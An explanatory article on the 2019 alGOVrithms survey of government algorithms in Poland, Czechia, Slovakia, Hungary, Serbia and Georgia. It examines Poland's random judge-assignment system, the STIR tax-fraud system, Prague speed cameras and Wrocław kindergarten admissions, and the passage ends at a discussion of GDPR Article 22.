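# Krzysztof Izdebski and the 2019 alGOVrithms report on government algorithms in Central and Eastern Europe

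## Who made the report and how they gathered the evidence

*alGOVrithms – State of Play* surveys the software that public authorities in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Serbia and Georgia used in decisions about citizens. The Polish non-governmental foundation ePaństwo published it in May 2019 with partners from Central and Eastern Europe. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer who was then ePaństwo's policy director, edited the report and wrote it with Škop and others. According to the abstract, authorities used such software for speed control and to assign judges, choose what to inspect, distribute social benefits, detect fraud and preselect contractors for public procurement.

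### Rules, algorithms, source code and machine learning

The survey covers automated decision-making. In an article about the report for the website Apolitical, Izdebski described this as a system that uses automated reasoning "to aid or replace" a decision process that people would otherwise carry out. This definition covers a great deal of software because it includes systems that only aid a decision. It applies when a clerk signs a list that a computer has drawn up, as well as when an office's computer sends out letters by itself.

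Suppose a town council offers a heating allowance to households with a monthly income of at most 1,000 euros per person, with priority for the poorest if money runs short. An algorithm is a series of steps that puts these rules into effect. Here it would add up each household's income, divide it by the number of people, discard the households over the limit, sort the rest from poorest to richest, and pay them in that order until the budget runs out. Source code is the text in which a programmer writes those steps for a computer to carry out.

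Code can differ from the rule it is meant to implement. If the council decided on "at or below 1,000" and the programmer types "below 1,000", a family of four with exactly 4,000 euros loses its allowance, and nobody reading the rule will see why. Programmers also have to fill in what the rule left open. When two households have the same income and there is money for only one, the program needs a way to choose, perhaps by who applied first, and a programmer may have picked that method without a council vote. A ministry's description of its algorithm is therefore a poor substitute for the code.

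With machine learning, the town hall gives the program several thousand old applications and the clerks' decisions on them, instead of a written income limit. The program adjusts numerical weights until its answers come close to the clerks', then applies those weights to new applicants. If the clerks were harder on one neighbourhood, the program probably will be too. Izdebski (2023), in *The Digital Battlefield for Democratic Principles*, later made the same distinction between systems whose criteria change as they find patterns in data and simpler tools with fixed criteria. He held that either kind can lead to people being mistreated because of their personal information, even where no official intends it.

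### The authors, their partners and the money

Izdebski came to algorithms from freedom of information law. The speakers' list for the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019* (2019) describes him as a lawyer who specialises in access to public information and its re-use. That background fits the survey, whose researchers spent much of their effort asking authorities for information.

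The Serbian research catalogue eNauka lists six authors for *alGOVrithms* (2019): Michal Škop, Miklós Merényi, Teona Turashvili, Krzysztof Izdebski, Daniel Kerekeš and Vujo Ilić. Some bibliographies put Izdebski first and others Škop, so a reader may find the report under either name.

Five organisations did the research. ePaństwo, since renamed the Moje Państwo Foundation, covered Poland; KohoVolit.eu covered Czechia and Slovakia; K-Monitor covered Hungary; the Institute for Development of Freedom of Information (IDFI) covered Georgia; and the Center for Research, Transparency and Accountability (CRTA) covered Serbia. According to CRTA's *alGOVrithms* page, the researchers gathered their data between November 2018 and April 2019. CRTA put the report online on 21 May 2019, and IDFI published the findings and recommendations a week later.

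The International Visegrad Fund paid for the report through a grant titled "alGOVrithms. Are citizens governed by computer programs?" The governments of Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia finance the fund to support regional cooperation, so four of the six governments studied in the report indirectly funded it.

### What counts as an alGOVrithm

The researchers coined the word "alGOVrithm" for what they were studying, which is broadly an automated process that authorities use in decisions affecting citizens' well-being. The exact definition differs between the two later editions of the survey, both of which trace the idea to the 2019 team.

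Škop, Vincze and colleagues (2021) said in the second edition, *alGOVrithms 2.0*, that they were using the first team's interpretation of the term. They wrote of "automated selection or filtering processes" whose output "directly or indirectly influences the citizens' well-being". In the third edition, *alGOVrithms 3.0*, Škop, Vincze and colleagues (2023) also date the term to 2019, but they define it as "automated processes" that authorities may use "directly or indirectly" and whose output "directly influences" well-being.

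The 2021 wording leaves out software that neither selects nor filters. A program that only calculates the size of an allowance, for example, is an automated process but is hard to call a filter. The word "indirectly" also applies to different things in the two versions. In 2021 the effect on citizens could be indirect, which covers a tool for shortlisting the firms that may build a road. In 2023 the software's part in the decision could be indirect but its effect had to be direct, although Škop and colleagues include indirect influence on citizens in the next paragraph.

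The systems in the 2019 abstract fit the 2021 wording better. Nearly all of them select something (a judge, a speeding driver, a batch of goods to inspect), and preselecting contractors affects most citizens only indirectly. This suggests, but does not prove, that the narrower 2021 wording is closer to what the first team had in mind. For reading the survey, it matters more that neither version requires artificial intelligence or requires the computer to make the final decision.

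### Why the researchers looked at simple software

In 2018 and 2019 governments in the region were discussing artificial intelligence. Tarkowski described the Polish discussions in *Poland*, a country chapter for the German research organisation AlgorithmWatch. Around 200 people took part in government working groups between August and October 2018, and in November the Ministry of Digital Affairs published its proposals for an AI strategy. The attached action plan for 2018–2019 contained one AI application, a chatbot for the national register of qualifications.

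Since 2014, Polish job centres had been using a simple program to sort unemployed people into three categories based on a 24-question questionnaire. The category determined what help a person could get. Staff could overrule the program, but according to official figures cited by Tarkowski, they did so in less than 1 per cent of cases.

Izdebski criticised this gap between the debate and the software in use. Many governments, Izdebski wrote, treated automated decision-making as groundwork for introducing AI into offices and courts, when they should have been looking at "the actual state of play", which is also the report's subtitle. In the 2023 edition, Škop and colleagues recalled that public discussion in 2019 linked AI with a fantasy future, although more than half of Poles knew that AI and algorithms were already widely used in entertainment, learning or shopping.

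The researchers found AI or machine learning at only one institution, which supports their decision not to limit the survey to AI. Tarkowski, in a separate account of Poland, also called the programs in public use there relatively simple. If the survey had covered only AI, it would have contained almost nothing, and readers might have concluded that computers played little part in government in the region.

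Others in Poland soon took the same view. In December 2019, *AlgoPolska* (Mileszyk, Paszcza and Tarkowski, 2019) proposed that the public debate move from AI to automated decision-making, because handing a decision to a computer has social effects whether the computer runs a neural network or a few hard-coded rules. It also adopted AlgorithmWatch's definition, which covers the whole procedure by which an institution delegates a decision and carries it out with the help of an automated model. Under that definition, the clerk, the form and any appeal are as much a part of the system as the program.

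Even a person who has the complete program may be unable to say why a machine learning system refused a particular applicant. With fixed rules, a competent reader can usually work this out from the code, so secrecy about simple software is harder to excuse. When the Polish Ministry of Justice refused to disclose how its program assigned judges to cases, the obstacle was the ministry's decision and had little to do with the program's complexity.

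### How they gathered the evidence

The fullest account of the method comes from the second edition. Škop and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had taken over the method of the first edition and adjusted it at an online workshop in October 2020. In that second round the work went like this:

1. Researchers in each country did desk research.
2. They interviewed experts and decision-makers, often before sending any formal request, so as to learn the subject and find out how much the officials knew about it.
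3. They sent freedom of information requests, which a public body must answer by law, either by disclosing the information or by giving grounds for refusal. Each researcher decided which institutions to ask and whom to interview.
4. They worked from a common questionnaire with six topics. It asked whether authorities used algorithms and which ones, how each worked, what law or internal regulation governed it, who had created it and under what tender, who could see the algorithm and its code, and who checked its accuracy and heard appeals.
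5. They wrote a draft for each country, and the team merged the drafts into one report.

Not all of this is certain for 2019, but the written inquiries are. IDFI's *alGOVrithms* (2019) page, which reproduces the findings, records that the Polish justice minister refused a request from ePaństwo and that Slovakia's Judiciary Council told the researcher it did not have the source code of its own tool. The findings also show evidence of desk research, since they refer to particular court rules and statutes in Georgia, Poland, Serbia and Hungary. The work was also divided by country, since the findings quote what "the researcher" in Georgia had noted and then extend it to the other five countries.

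The evidence that the 2019 report used interviews and a common questionnaire is indirect. It consists of the 2021 statement that the method came from the first edition, and the 2019 findings themselves. Those findings cover much the same topics (regulation, ownership, access to the code, auditing and remedies), which a shared list of questions would explain well. The details of the second round, such as interviewing officials first, may have been new in 2020.

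One piece of the Polish evidence probably predates the project. Tarkowski dates the ministry's refusal of a request from ePaństwo and another organisation, Watchdog Polska, to 2017, a year before the grant research began. ePaństwo was therefore a party to the dispute it reported on, which helps explain why the judge-assignment program features so prominently in the survey.

### What this kind of evidence can show

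Writing to public bodies is a good way to establish that a system exists, because it is enough for an office to name its program or for a regulation to provide for one. It is also a good way to document secrecy, because a written refusal, with the grounds given for it, is direct evidence that information was withheld.

Information requests cannot produce a full count of government algorithms. A request works only if the official who opens it understands the question, and many did not. Škop and the other authors noted that some offices replied only that they used computers, so surely some algorithms were involved. The researchers could not get better information from the centre either. IDFI reported that coordinating authorities such as prime ministers did not know that bodies under them had already introduced algorithms. An answer of "none" from such an office might mean that it had no system,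 or that nobody there recognised the one it had.

The survey is a poor basis for ranking the six countries, because the number of systems found in each depends on how many offices a researcher wrote to, which ones, and how well the country's information law works. A government that answers requests candidly will appear to have more algorithms than one that ignores them.

The method is weakest at showing whether the programs made mistakes or treated some groups worse than others. In the town hall example, a researcher would need either the code or a large set of applications with their results to find the family wrongly refused at exactly 1,000 euros per person. Authorities generally withheld the code. The survey can therefore support the claim that outsiders could not check for bias, but it contains no error rates.

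The survey's negative findings also call for some caution. The researchers stated in the abstract that there were no ethical standards in place, but in the findings that IDFI published, they wrote that they had not found any examples of ethical frameworks. This kind of search can support only the second statement.

### Whether it was the first

The findings also include the claim that the report was "probably the first document describing the broad perspective of this phenomenon". Taken literally, this is wrong. Almost four months earlier, on 29 January 2019, AlgorithmWatch had published a survey of automated decision-making in the European Union, *Automating Society 2019* (2019), and presented it at the European Parliament. Tarkowski's chapter on Poland in that survey already described the assignment of judges, the allocation of nursery places in Wrocław, the national speed camera network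 and the profiling of the unemployed, and it mentioned ePaństwo's alGOVrithms project as work in progress. New Zealand's government had also issued a report on its own agencies' algorithms in October 2018, and data.govt.nz's *Report provides valuable insights into algorithm use* (2018) called that report the first of its kind.

alGOVrithms may well have been the first study of government algorithms across this particular group of countries. AlgorithmWatch surveyed the European Union, to which Serbia and Georgia did not belong, and its Polish chapter also covered private companies, including one that detects payment fraud and another that motivates employees with games. ePaństwo and its partners studied only governments and asked authorities both inside and outside the EU about their algorithms.

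## Software that assigns judges to court cases

Of the programs in the survey, those that assign judges have the closest tie to a basic right, the right to a fair trial. That right includes a judge whom neither the opponent nor the government has picked for the case. One judge may pass shorter sentences than another, or rule against the state more often, so anyone who can choose the judge can influence the verdict without speaking to them. Škop and colleagues noted in the 2023 edition that the choice of judge affects the right to a fair trial even when the program that makes it uses no AI.

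Random assignment is meant to prevent anyone from choosing which judge hears a case. It protects the parties only if nobody can decide which judges are included in the draw or repeat the draw after an unwelcome result. Most of the argument over the Polish software concerns these two conditions.

### Poland's move to a computer draw

Before 2018, court staff in Poland numbered incoming cases and gave each one to the next judge on a list (Pytlewska, 2020). If some judges had more work than others, the head of the division changed the order. This gave the division head a lawful reason to move a case from one judge to another, and the official view became that such rules could not guarantee impartiality.

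The Random Case Allocation System, which the 2019 text calls the Random Allocation of Judges System, replaced the list in January 2018. It covers the common courts, which hear ordinary civil and criminal cases. Its legal basis was a regulation of 28 December 2017, in which the Minister of Justice amended the rules for the operation of those courts. The minister's own department also ran the program. The change was part of a bitterly disputed reform of the judiciary, which is why, according to Tarkowski, this system drew public attention when other government software did not.

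### How the program draws a judge

The steps below select the reporting judge, who leads the case and writes the reasons for the decision. They follow the Polish Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), which describes version 1.18, in use since 24 June 2025.

1. At a scheduled time the program lists the cases that need a judge, by court division and then by category of case. It takes the cases within each category in random order.
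2. For each case it lists the division's judges in that category. It leaves out judges who take no share of such cases, judges on leave of more than three working days, and judges whose intake the court has suspended. It also leaves out anyone whom court staff have excluded from the case, the category or all draws.
3. It sorts the remaining judges by their load in the category, lightest first. The first half of the list, rounded up, forms the pool, which normally holds at most four judges.
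4. It puts the judges in the pool in random order and numbers them.
5. It generates a random number for the case, divides it by the size of the pool and adds one to the remainder. The judge with that number gets the case.
6. It adds the cost of the case to that judge's load.

The cost follows a formula:

cost = weight of the case × 252 ÷ (252 − days absent) × 1 ÷ assignment ratio

Here 252 is the assumed number of working days in a year, and the days absent are normally those in the past year. The assignment ratio is 1 for a judge with a full share of cases and 0.5 for one with half a share. Each case therefore adds twice as much to the second judge's load, and over time that judge gets about half as many. The absence factor likewise makes each case count for more if a judge has been on leave. Without it, a judge who came back after three months would have the lightest load in the division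 and would keep getting cases until it matched everyone else's. The program caps this factor at 4, which it reaches after 189 days away.

The draw works differently in small divisions. If only two judges are available, the one with the lighter workload is normally entered twice and so has a two-in-three chance of getting the case, according to the Polish Ministry of Justice's guide to reading the report on a draw, *Wyjaśnienie treści pełnego raportu z przydziału sprawy przez System Losowego Przydziału Spraw*. If only one judge is available, that judge gets the case without a draw.

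### A draw with numbers

This illustration applies the published rules to invented judges and figures. Seven judges in a division handle a category of civil cases. Their loads are small because the ministry adjusts them to show the differences between judges rather than running totals.

| Judge | Load before the draw | Place in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | In the pool, number 3 |
| B | 0.50 | In the pool, number 1 |
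| G | 0.80 | Left out, on two weeks' leave |
| C | 1.10 | In the pool, number 2 |
| D | 2.00 | Outside the pool |
| E | 3.20 | Outside the pool |
| F | 4.00 | Outside the pool |

Six judges remain once G drops out, so the pool holds three. The program generates the number 8,317, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Adding one gives 2, so judge C gets the case.

C has an assignment ratio of 0.5 and missed 42 working days in the past year. C's absence factor is 252 ÷ 210, or 1.2, so a case of weight 1 adds 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 to C's load. The load rises from 1.10 to 3.50, which puts C behind D and E. If the same six judges are available for the next case, the pool will be A, B and D.

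Judges A, B and C each had one chance in three of being drawn, and D, E and F had none. *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*, by Citizens Network Watchdog Poland (Watchdog Polska), quotes a rule on drawing panels after an indictment. It requires the minister to take account of the need to give all judges of a court or section an equal chance in each case. The rule may not apply to every draw the program makes, but the program gives up equal chances in each case to keep workloads even. Anyone who knows the workloads can therefore narrow the candidates to a handful before the draw.

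The pool also gives some power to whoever enters the data, even when the random number generator works perfectly. Suppose someone wants D to hear the case. If a staff member excludes A, five judges remain, the pool becomes B, C and D, and D's chance rises from zero to one in three. If B is excluded too, the pool shrinks to C and D, and D's chance rises to one in two.

### The ministry's refusal

The ministry refused ePaństwo's request, arguing that the algorithm consisted of technical information, which was not public information under the Polish Act on Access to Public Information. Watchdog Polska asked for the source code and was also told that it was not public information. Izdebski wrote in 2019 that judges, too, had no access to information about the assignment systems in Poland, Georgia and Serbia.

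The ministry's argument is reasonable for parts of any program. Citizens would learn nothing about how the state treats them from seeing how a database formats dates, and publishing a server's security settings would mainly help intruders.

The rules of the draw decide who may hear a case, so it would be odd to call them technical. Suppose a clerk draws slips of paper under a written instruction to include only the less busy half of the judges and never more than four names. The content of that instruction stays the same when a programmer turns it into code. Keeping the rules secret also does little for security, since a lottery with sound random numbers stays unpredictable when everyone knows its rules.

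### The lawsuits

The courts took several years to reach a similar view. In 2018 the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw refused to recognise the algorithm as public information, according to *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information* by DELab UW, a research centre at the University of Warsaw. ePaństwo carried on with support from the Digital Freedom Fund, which funds digital rights litigation. In the fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022), Izdebski says it also provided workshops and other help.

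On 19 April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled for the foundation. It reasoned that the algorithm sets out the steps by which a particular judge is assigned to a case, and that this is information about how a public authority acts, even when a computer carries out the steps. "The technical nature of this information is due solely to technological progress," the court wrote, in a translation the foundation published under its new name, Moje Państwo Foundation, in *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021).

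The Polish Ministry of Justice (2021) then released 46 pages of text and diagrams, an extract from the analysts' documentation for version 1.11 that did not include the code. Jan Żankowski, an engineer at the foundation, concluded that a programmer could write a working version of the system from these pages, although they left some parameters unexplained.

In a later case, on 26 May 2022, the Supreme Administrative Court held for similar reasons that the source code should also be available on request. The ministry had still not released the code when Škop and colleagues published their third edition in March 2023.

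By then there was good reason to want to see the code. The Supreme Audit Office, which audits Polish public bodies, had examined the computerisation of the courts in 2020. It found that the ministry had not launched all the system's functions and that, by the end of the audit, cases were still not being assigned randomly and evenly, as the project intended. Škop and colleagues added that the ministry had skipped testing and consultation with judges. They also reported no known problems with draws in the previous two years and assumed that the ministry had fixed the earlier faults, though no outside expert had been able to examine the code.

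### The Polish system since 2023

The ministry has since become much more open about the results of draws. It was already attaching a printout of the judges in each draw and their weights to the case file. ePaństwo had gone to court for a report on all draws, and that case was still pending in September 2021. In March 2025 Mazur (2025), an under-secretary of state at the ministry, told parliament that anyone could look up the report on a draw by case number, and that bulk reports had been available as open data since October 2024. Mazur listed the algorithm among the things the public could consult but did not mention the source code.

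The same letter describes a member of parliament's question about a politically sensitive case over the Justice Fund, in which only one judge had supposedly taken part in the draw. The Regional Court in Warsaw denied this within three days and published the report on the professional judges. According to Mazur, people had probably seen a second report, on the draw of lay judges. Publishing the report was a good answer to the claim that there had been only one candidate, but it could not show whether the court had been right to exclude some judges or suspend the intake of others.

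In November 2025, Mazur (2025) sent parliament a list of nine faults found in the system since December 2023. Mazur said these were not critical and were quickly repaired, but that errors in the system's first year, 2018, were serious and significantly affected the assignment of cases. That year, the ministry was defending the algorithm's secrecy in court.

Publishing the algorithm would not reveal some of the nine faults. One let staff reduce a three-judge panel to a single judge through a particular sequence of steps, though the ministry knew of no court where this had happened. Another let them put a court referendary, an official who is not a judge, on a three-judge panel. A third did affect assignments. After an update on 24 June 2024, the program wrongly left out absent judges when it divided up a colleague's caseload. The ministry warned the courts three days later. Mazur dates the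 repair to 29 July 2025 but also puts it a month after the discovery, so the year is probably a misprint for 2024.

The ministry had also ordered a security audit, which included a review of the source code and was due to end on 10 January 2026. Mazur did not promise to publish the results. A security audit mainly tests whether someone can break into the system or tamper with it, not whether the system assigns cases fairly.

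Tampering had become a political issue by then. On 30 September 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, signed an ordinance that changed how courts form three-judge panels. The program still draws the reporting judge, as Żurek explained in a recording covered in 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025). The head of the division now chooses the other two. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) therefore overstates the change by presenting it as the end of the random draw. But the critics are right that a majority of the panel no longer comes from a draw, and those two judges can outvote the third.

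Żurek defended the change by saying that judges had called the system "ziobrolotek", a pun on the name of the former minister Zbigniew Ziobro and the Polish lottery. According to Żurek, IT specialists said that one person in the ministry had been able to decide which judge got which case. If true, this would be the most serious failing of all, but it is an allegation by a minister defending a new policy, and the report of the recording contains no evidence for it.

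A court has limited who can use information law to look into how a judge was drawn. A defendant in a criminal case asked the Regional Court in Zamość for the data behind the choice of the appeal judge, including the judges' workloads, the pool of judges and the identity of the staff who operated the program. The court's president refused, and on 3 February 2026 the provincial administrative court in Lublin upheld the refusal (*II SAB/Lu 183/25*). It accepted that data on draws are in principle public information, but held that people may not use the information act to pursue their own case, since a party can read the report on the draw in the case file.

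The person with the most reason to check a draw has to rely on the file, while someone with only a general interest in the courts may have a better claim under the act. Even the file may not be enough, because the ministry's guide to the full report lists the judges, their loads and the random number, but not the staff who entered the data.

### What an outsider can check

A reader can judge the rules from the algorithm alone. They can see that the pool excludes the busier half of the judges and ask whether the law allows this. With the report on a particular draw, they can also redo the calculation, as in the example above, and confirm that the number 8,317 leads to judge C.

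The bulk data make it possible to look for patterns. Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, noted that doubts about the system's randomness rested on qualitative evidence and that nobody had done a quantitative study. The suspicion came partly from press reports that the program had repeatedly given the same judge politically sensitive cases about the same person. Such a coincidence proves little, because it can happen by chance when the pool of judges is small. If three cases in a row were drawn from the same four judges, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that one judge got all three, and with two judges the chance would be 1 in 4. But each new case adds to a judge's load and may exclude that judge from the next pool, so a long run in a large division would be harder to explain. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher needs the pools and loads for each draw,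 which the reports now show.

The source code would show whether the program follows its description, including in unusual situations such as the replacement of a panel member. The code alone would not be enough because, as Żankowski pointed out, the ministry's computer might run a subtly altered version, someone might repeat a draw until the desired result came up, or the random numbers might not be random. To rule these out, an auditor would have to inspect the running system, its random number generator, and logs of every draw and every change to the data. Żankowski also asked who controlled the "Exclude from the draw" switch. According to the ministry's guide, a local administrator at the court can exclude a judge from a category or from all draws, and secretariat staff can exclude one from a particular case. Checking whether they had a good reason would require the court's records.

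To avoid much of this, Żankowski proposed that the ministry publish the list of judges and their data, then take its random number from a public source it did not control, such as that day's lottery results. If it published the data before the lottery, anyone could work out which judge should get the case, and so immediately detect an altered program or a secret second draw. False entries about absences or exclusions would still be possible, but the public could see them.

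### Georgia, Serbia and Slovakia

Georgia amended its Organic Law on Common Courts to provide for the draw, giving it a firmer legal basis than Poland's. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian human rights organisation, reports that the system began as a pilot in Rustavi and has covered the whole country since 31 December 2017. The center called the change one of the most significant improvements in the Georgian judiciary.

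The statute did not stop people from working around the random draw. IDFI, the institute that did the Georgian part of the survey, found in *A new system of case distribution in common courts* that the High Council of Justice had greatly lengthened the list of cases exempt from random distribution. Court chairpersons could still assign judges to narrow specialties, and a specialty with only one or two judges leaves little room for random selection. When the program failed, staff handed out cases in sequence, much as Polish courts had done before 2018. Amiranashvili (2025) has since concluded that digitalisation cannot by itself resolve Georgia's problems with judicial independence.

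Serbia regulated the selection of judges in its Court Rules of Procedure of 2009. It was the only one of the six countries where Škop and the other researchers found an outside audit of any system. The European Union, which had helped pay for the software, had audited it, but the published findings do not give the results. An audit of that kind at least lets someone other than the owner examine the system, even if a donor may care mostly about whether its money bought a working product. Poland's system had not had such an outside examination by 2019.

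The Slovak Judiciary Council did not have the source code for a tool that belonged to an outside company. The findings do not describe what the tool did, so it may not have assigned cases. The Polish ministry had its tool's code but withheld it, so a court could order the ministry to release it. A similar order against the Slovak council would have achieved little, because the council had no code to release. The council would have needed a contract with the company that gave it access to the code.

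## Tax fraud detection, speed cameras and kindergarten places

STIR is a Polish clearing-house system that analyses bank data to detect tax fraud. The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for the program that assigns judges, because a trader who knows which payments alert the tax office can make different ones.

### From bank data to a blocked account

STIR is aimed mainly at VAT fraud. Suppose firm A buys goods from another EU country, sells them in Poland to firm B for 1 million złoty plus 230,000 złoty of VAT, and disappears without paying the tax. B sells the goods abroad at a zero rate and claims the 230,000 złoty back from the state. If the goods then return to Poland, the firms can repeat the scheme, which is why it is called a carousel. Some firms in such a chain do not know they are part of it, according to *The Assessment of the Bank Account Blockade by the Use of STIR* (Witczak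 and Valihura, 2026).

An ordinary audit would probably reach A's account after the money had gone. STIR is meant to be faster:

1. Banks and credit unions send the clearing house the details of business accounts and daily lists of transactions, including the sender, recipient, amount and description of each payment.
2. An algorithm gives each business a risk indicator. Tarkowski lists five kinds of criteria from the tax code: whether transactions make economic sense for the business, whether they involve high-risk countries, whether its line of trade is prone to fraud, whether it behaves unusually, and whether it has links to suspect firms.
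3. Officials of the National Revenue Administration, Poland's tax authority, carry out their own risk analysis using the indicator and other data.
4. The head of the administration, or an official authorised to act for the head, may order a bank to block the account for up to 72 hours.
5. They may then extend the block by up to three months if they have good reason to fear that the business will not pay a tax debt of more than 10,000 euros.

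A person therefore decides whether to block an account, at least formally. The administration's figures for 2020 suggest that officials do not simply follow the indicator. According to Krajowa Administracja Skarbowa's *Sprawozdanie w zakresie przeciwdziałania wykorzystywaniu działalności banków i spółdzielczych kas oszczędnościowo-kredytowych* (2021), the system had placed about 81,000 businesses in raised-risk groups by the end of 2020. Officials blocked the accounts of 196 businesses that year, or roughly one for every 400 flagged.

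Officials almost never let an account block lapse after 72 hours. They extended the block for all 1,020 accounts in 2020 and, by Witczak and Valihura's figures, in 1,126 of 1,135 cases from 2022 to 2025. This may be because officials only start a block when they already have a strong case. But a block will probably last much longer than three days, and the tax office can also strike the firm off the VAT register without telling it.

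In 2020, officials blocked 96 million złoty in bank accounts. The administration estimated the tax losses in the same cases at 661 million, so even with daily bank data, officials found only about a seventh of the missing money in the accounts.

### Secrecy and the right to contest a block

The law that introduced STIR made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to disclose its algorithms or risk indicators without authorisation. An amending bill in the records of the Senat, the upper house of parliament, allows the clearing house to give the indicator only to the head of the revenue administration, banks and credit unions, and not to the account holder.

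Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the system flagged any firm that sent more than 80 per cent of its income abroad within a day, a fraudster who knew this would send 79 per cent or wait longer than a day. The broad criteria are already in the tax code, but they are too general to help a fraudster much.

The argument does not cover everything the authorities withheld. ePaństwo asked the finance ministry for the contract with the outside contractor that the clearing house could hire to maintain STIR, and for information about that contractor. The ministry refused because the clearing house is a private company. In *Anti-fraud algorithm is silently controlling COVID-19 subsidies in Poland*, Izdebski described similar secrecy around a later system that checked firms' applications for pandemic aid. Škop and colleagues reported that the Central Anticorruption Bureau refused to disclose even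 the cost of that system, though it is hard to see how knowing the cost would help a fraudster avoid detection.

A business whose accounts are blocked needs to know why officials suspect it. Suppose they block a clothing wholesaler's accounts because it sends most of its income abroad on the day the money arrives. The owner may be able to explain this with contracts and delivery notes, but only after learning which transfers looked suspicious. Officials can identify these transfers without revealing the system's thresholds or weights. A gang with several blocked companies could compare the explanations and work out part of the method, but this risk seems smaller than the harm to an honest firm that cannot pay its staff for three months.

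Since 2018 nobody has been able to appeal against the 72-hour block, but the owner can challenge an extension, first within the administration and then in court. Witczak and Valihura cite legal scholars who hold that the court must then also examine the grounds for the original block. They also cite a proposal to require officials to give reasons for the 72-hour block.

By the time of the official report, judges had dismissed 32 of the complaints that businesses filed over the administration head's extensions in 2020 and upheld eight. A success rate of one in five is not negligible for such a drastic measure. From 2022 to 2025, businesses filed 177 complaints and the provincial courts set aside 27 orders.

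Witczak and Valihura conclude that the tax authorities do not abuse their power, partly because the Supreme Administrative Court sided with them in all seven judgments they studied. This is good evidence that officials generally stay within the law, but the legal standard is low. In December 2018 the administrative court in Warsaw held that the authorities could extend a block without formally taking evidence. It was enough to analyse the flows of money and assume a risk of fraud, so a business can lose its case without having done anything wrong.

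The government's reply to a question in the Sejm, the lower house, is weaker still. The government rejected the charge that officials were blocking honest taxpayers' accounts, saying that the law allows blocks only for businesses that may be involved in fraud, but such a business can turn out to be honest.

### What the police officer checks in Prague

The 2019 alGOVrithms report found automated speed measurement in all six countries and used Prague as its example. The details below come from the second edition, in which Škop and colleagues described the system as it was around 2021.

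Prague then had more than 60 devices. About 20 used radar, and the rest calculated a car's average speed from the time it took to travel between two points. The equipment automatically measured the speed, photographed the car and read its number plate. The owner faced a fine of 600 crowns (about 25 euros) for driving up to 20 kilometres an hour over the limit, or 1,000 crowns for 20 to 40 over. Officials decided more serious cases individually.

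A member of the municipal police reviewed each fine. At one minute each, about 300,000 fines a year would take 5,000 hours, or full-time work for about three officers. A minute is enough to compare the plate in the photograph with the one the software read. The officer cannot tell from a photograph whether the recorded speed is right, and has to trust the device and the state-licensed body that verified it.

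The review also missed some visible mistakes. Courts threw out fines because the photograph showed more than one car or a tree hid the vehicle, and an attentive officer could have noticed either problem.

An officer who sees only proposed fines also cannot notice the cars that the system wrongly leaves out. Czech media alleged that some local politicians' cars were on a list of exempt vehicles, though Škop and colleagues found no verified problems with fairness. In Poland, Tarkowski reported that the national camera system failed to fine drivers of electric cars because incomplete registry data made the software treat the cars as exempt.

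The contracts for the Prague system were public, but they did not mention algorithms, and the supplier owned the code. The city's website described the system only briefly, and drivers got no explanation of how it reached a result. They could still go to court, where they won individual cases and some general rulings, for example that the staff of a private company may not carry out the measurements.

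Czech drivers continue to bring such cases. In an action filed in March 2025 at the Krajský soud v Českých Budějovicích, a regional court, a vehicle owner argued that the device had not been working unattended, because an officer in a patrol car nearby could have stopped the driver. Under the rule, the owner is liable when an automated device used without an operator detects the offence. The law can thus treat the detection as automatic even when an officer later decides on the fine.

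### Children or staff in Wrocław

Izdebski wrote in 2019 that Wrocław had introduced software for "the recruitment of staff for local kindergartens". An Australian website reprinted the article under the headline *AI was supposed to help this city recruit staff for local kindergartens* (2019). But in the survey's abstract, Škop, Izdebski and their co-authors wrote of officials using algorithms "to recruit children into nurseries".

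The abstract is right that the software allocated children. Tarkowski described it that way in January 2019, and the parents' complaints make little sense if the city was hiring teachers. The mistake probably came from translation, since the Polish word *rekrutacja* means both hiring and school admissions. Asseco Data Systems, which supplies the city's current admissions system, also uses "recruitment" in English to mean admissions. Its *Easier recruitment to schools and kindergartens in Wrocław* (2025) is about parents' applications and announces an AI assistant that helps parents submit documents.

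In a typical Polish city, parents enter information such as the number of children in the family, whether one parent is raising them alone, any disability and the family's finances. Software uses this to allocate kindergarten places. According to Eticas Foundation's *Polish algorithmic educational management system*, a malfunction in Wrocław sent hundreds of children to the wrong preschools in 2018, and officials apologised and had to move many of them in the middle of the school year.

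Izdebski quotes a parent who told a local news station that families had to organise on social networks, "compare results, collect errors" and report the faults to the city. The officials they questioned could not explain the results and referred the families to colleagues who knew no more. Letters to other institutions went unanswered.

Parents have to compare results with other families to find out whether one with fewer points got a place ahead of them. Under Polish education law, they can ask the kindergarten's admissions committee for the reasons for a refusal, appeal to the head of the kindergarten and then go to court, but this only works if the committee can explain what the software did.

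There is also much less reason for secrecy here than with STIR. If parents learn that the city gives extra points to single-parent families, some may lie about their circumstances, but the city can ask for documents. Publishing the points and the order in which the program fills places would have let parents check their own results.

### Benefits, inspections and tenders

The second edition gives named examples of the other uses listed in the abstract, such as benefits and tenders, though they are not findings from 2019. Hungary's state treasury used a program in decisions on maternity benefit, and Hungarian public buyers used automatic electronic auctions.

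The Hungarian tax authority told the researchers that it had been using algorithms for ten years to select tax and customs declarations for inspection or other measures. If so, the system was already running at the time of the first survey. The authority gave few other details and said the procurement documents were classified for national security reasons.

Czech quality control was more open. The law requires random sampling in fields such as food processing and the nuclear industry, and sets out a similar check on the signatures that presidential candidates collect. Škop and the other 2019 researchers had already noted that procedures written into Czech law were an exception to general secrecy.

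### Does a human in the process rule out Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Algorithmic Poland* (Tereszkiewicz, Namysłowska and colleagues, 2025) lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards must still be in place, such as a way to contest the decision. Article 22 applied in four of the six countries surveyed, since Georgia and Serbia were outside the EU.

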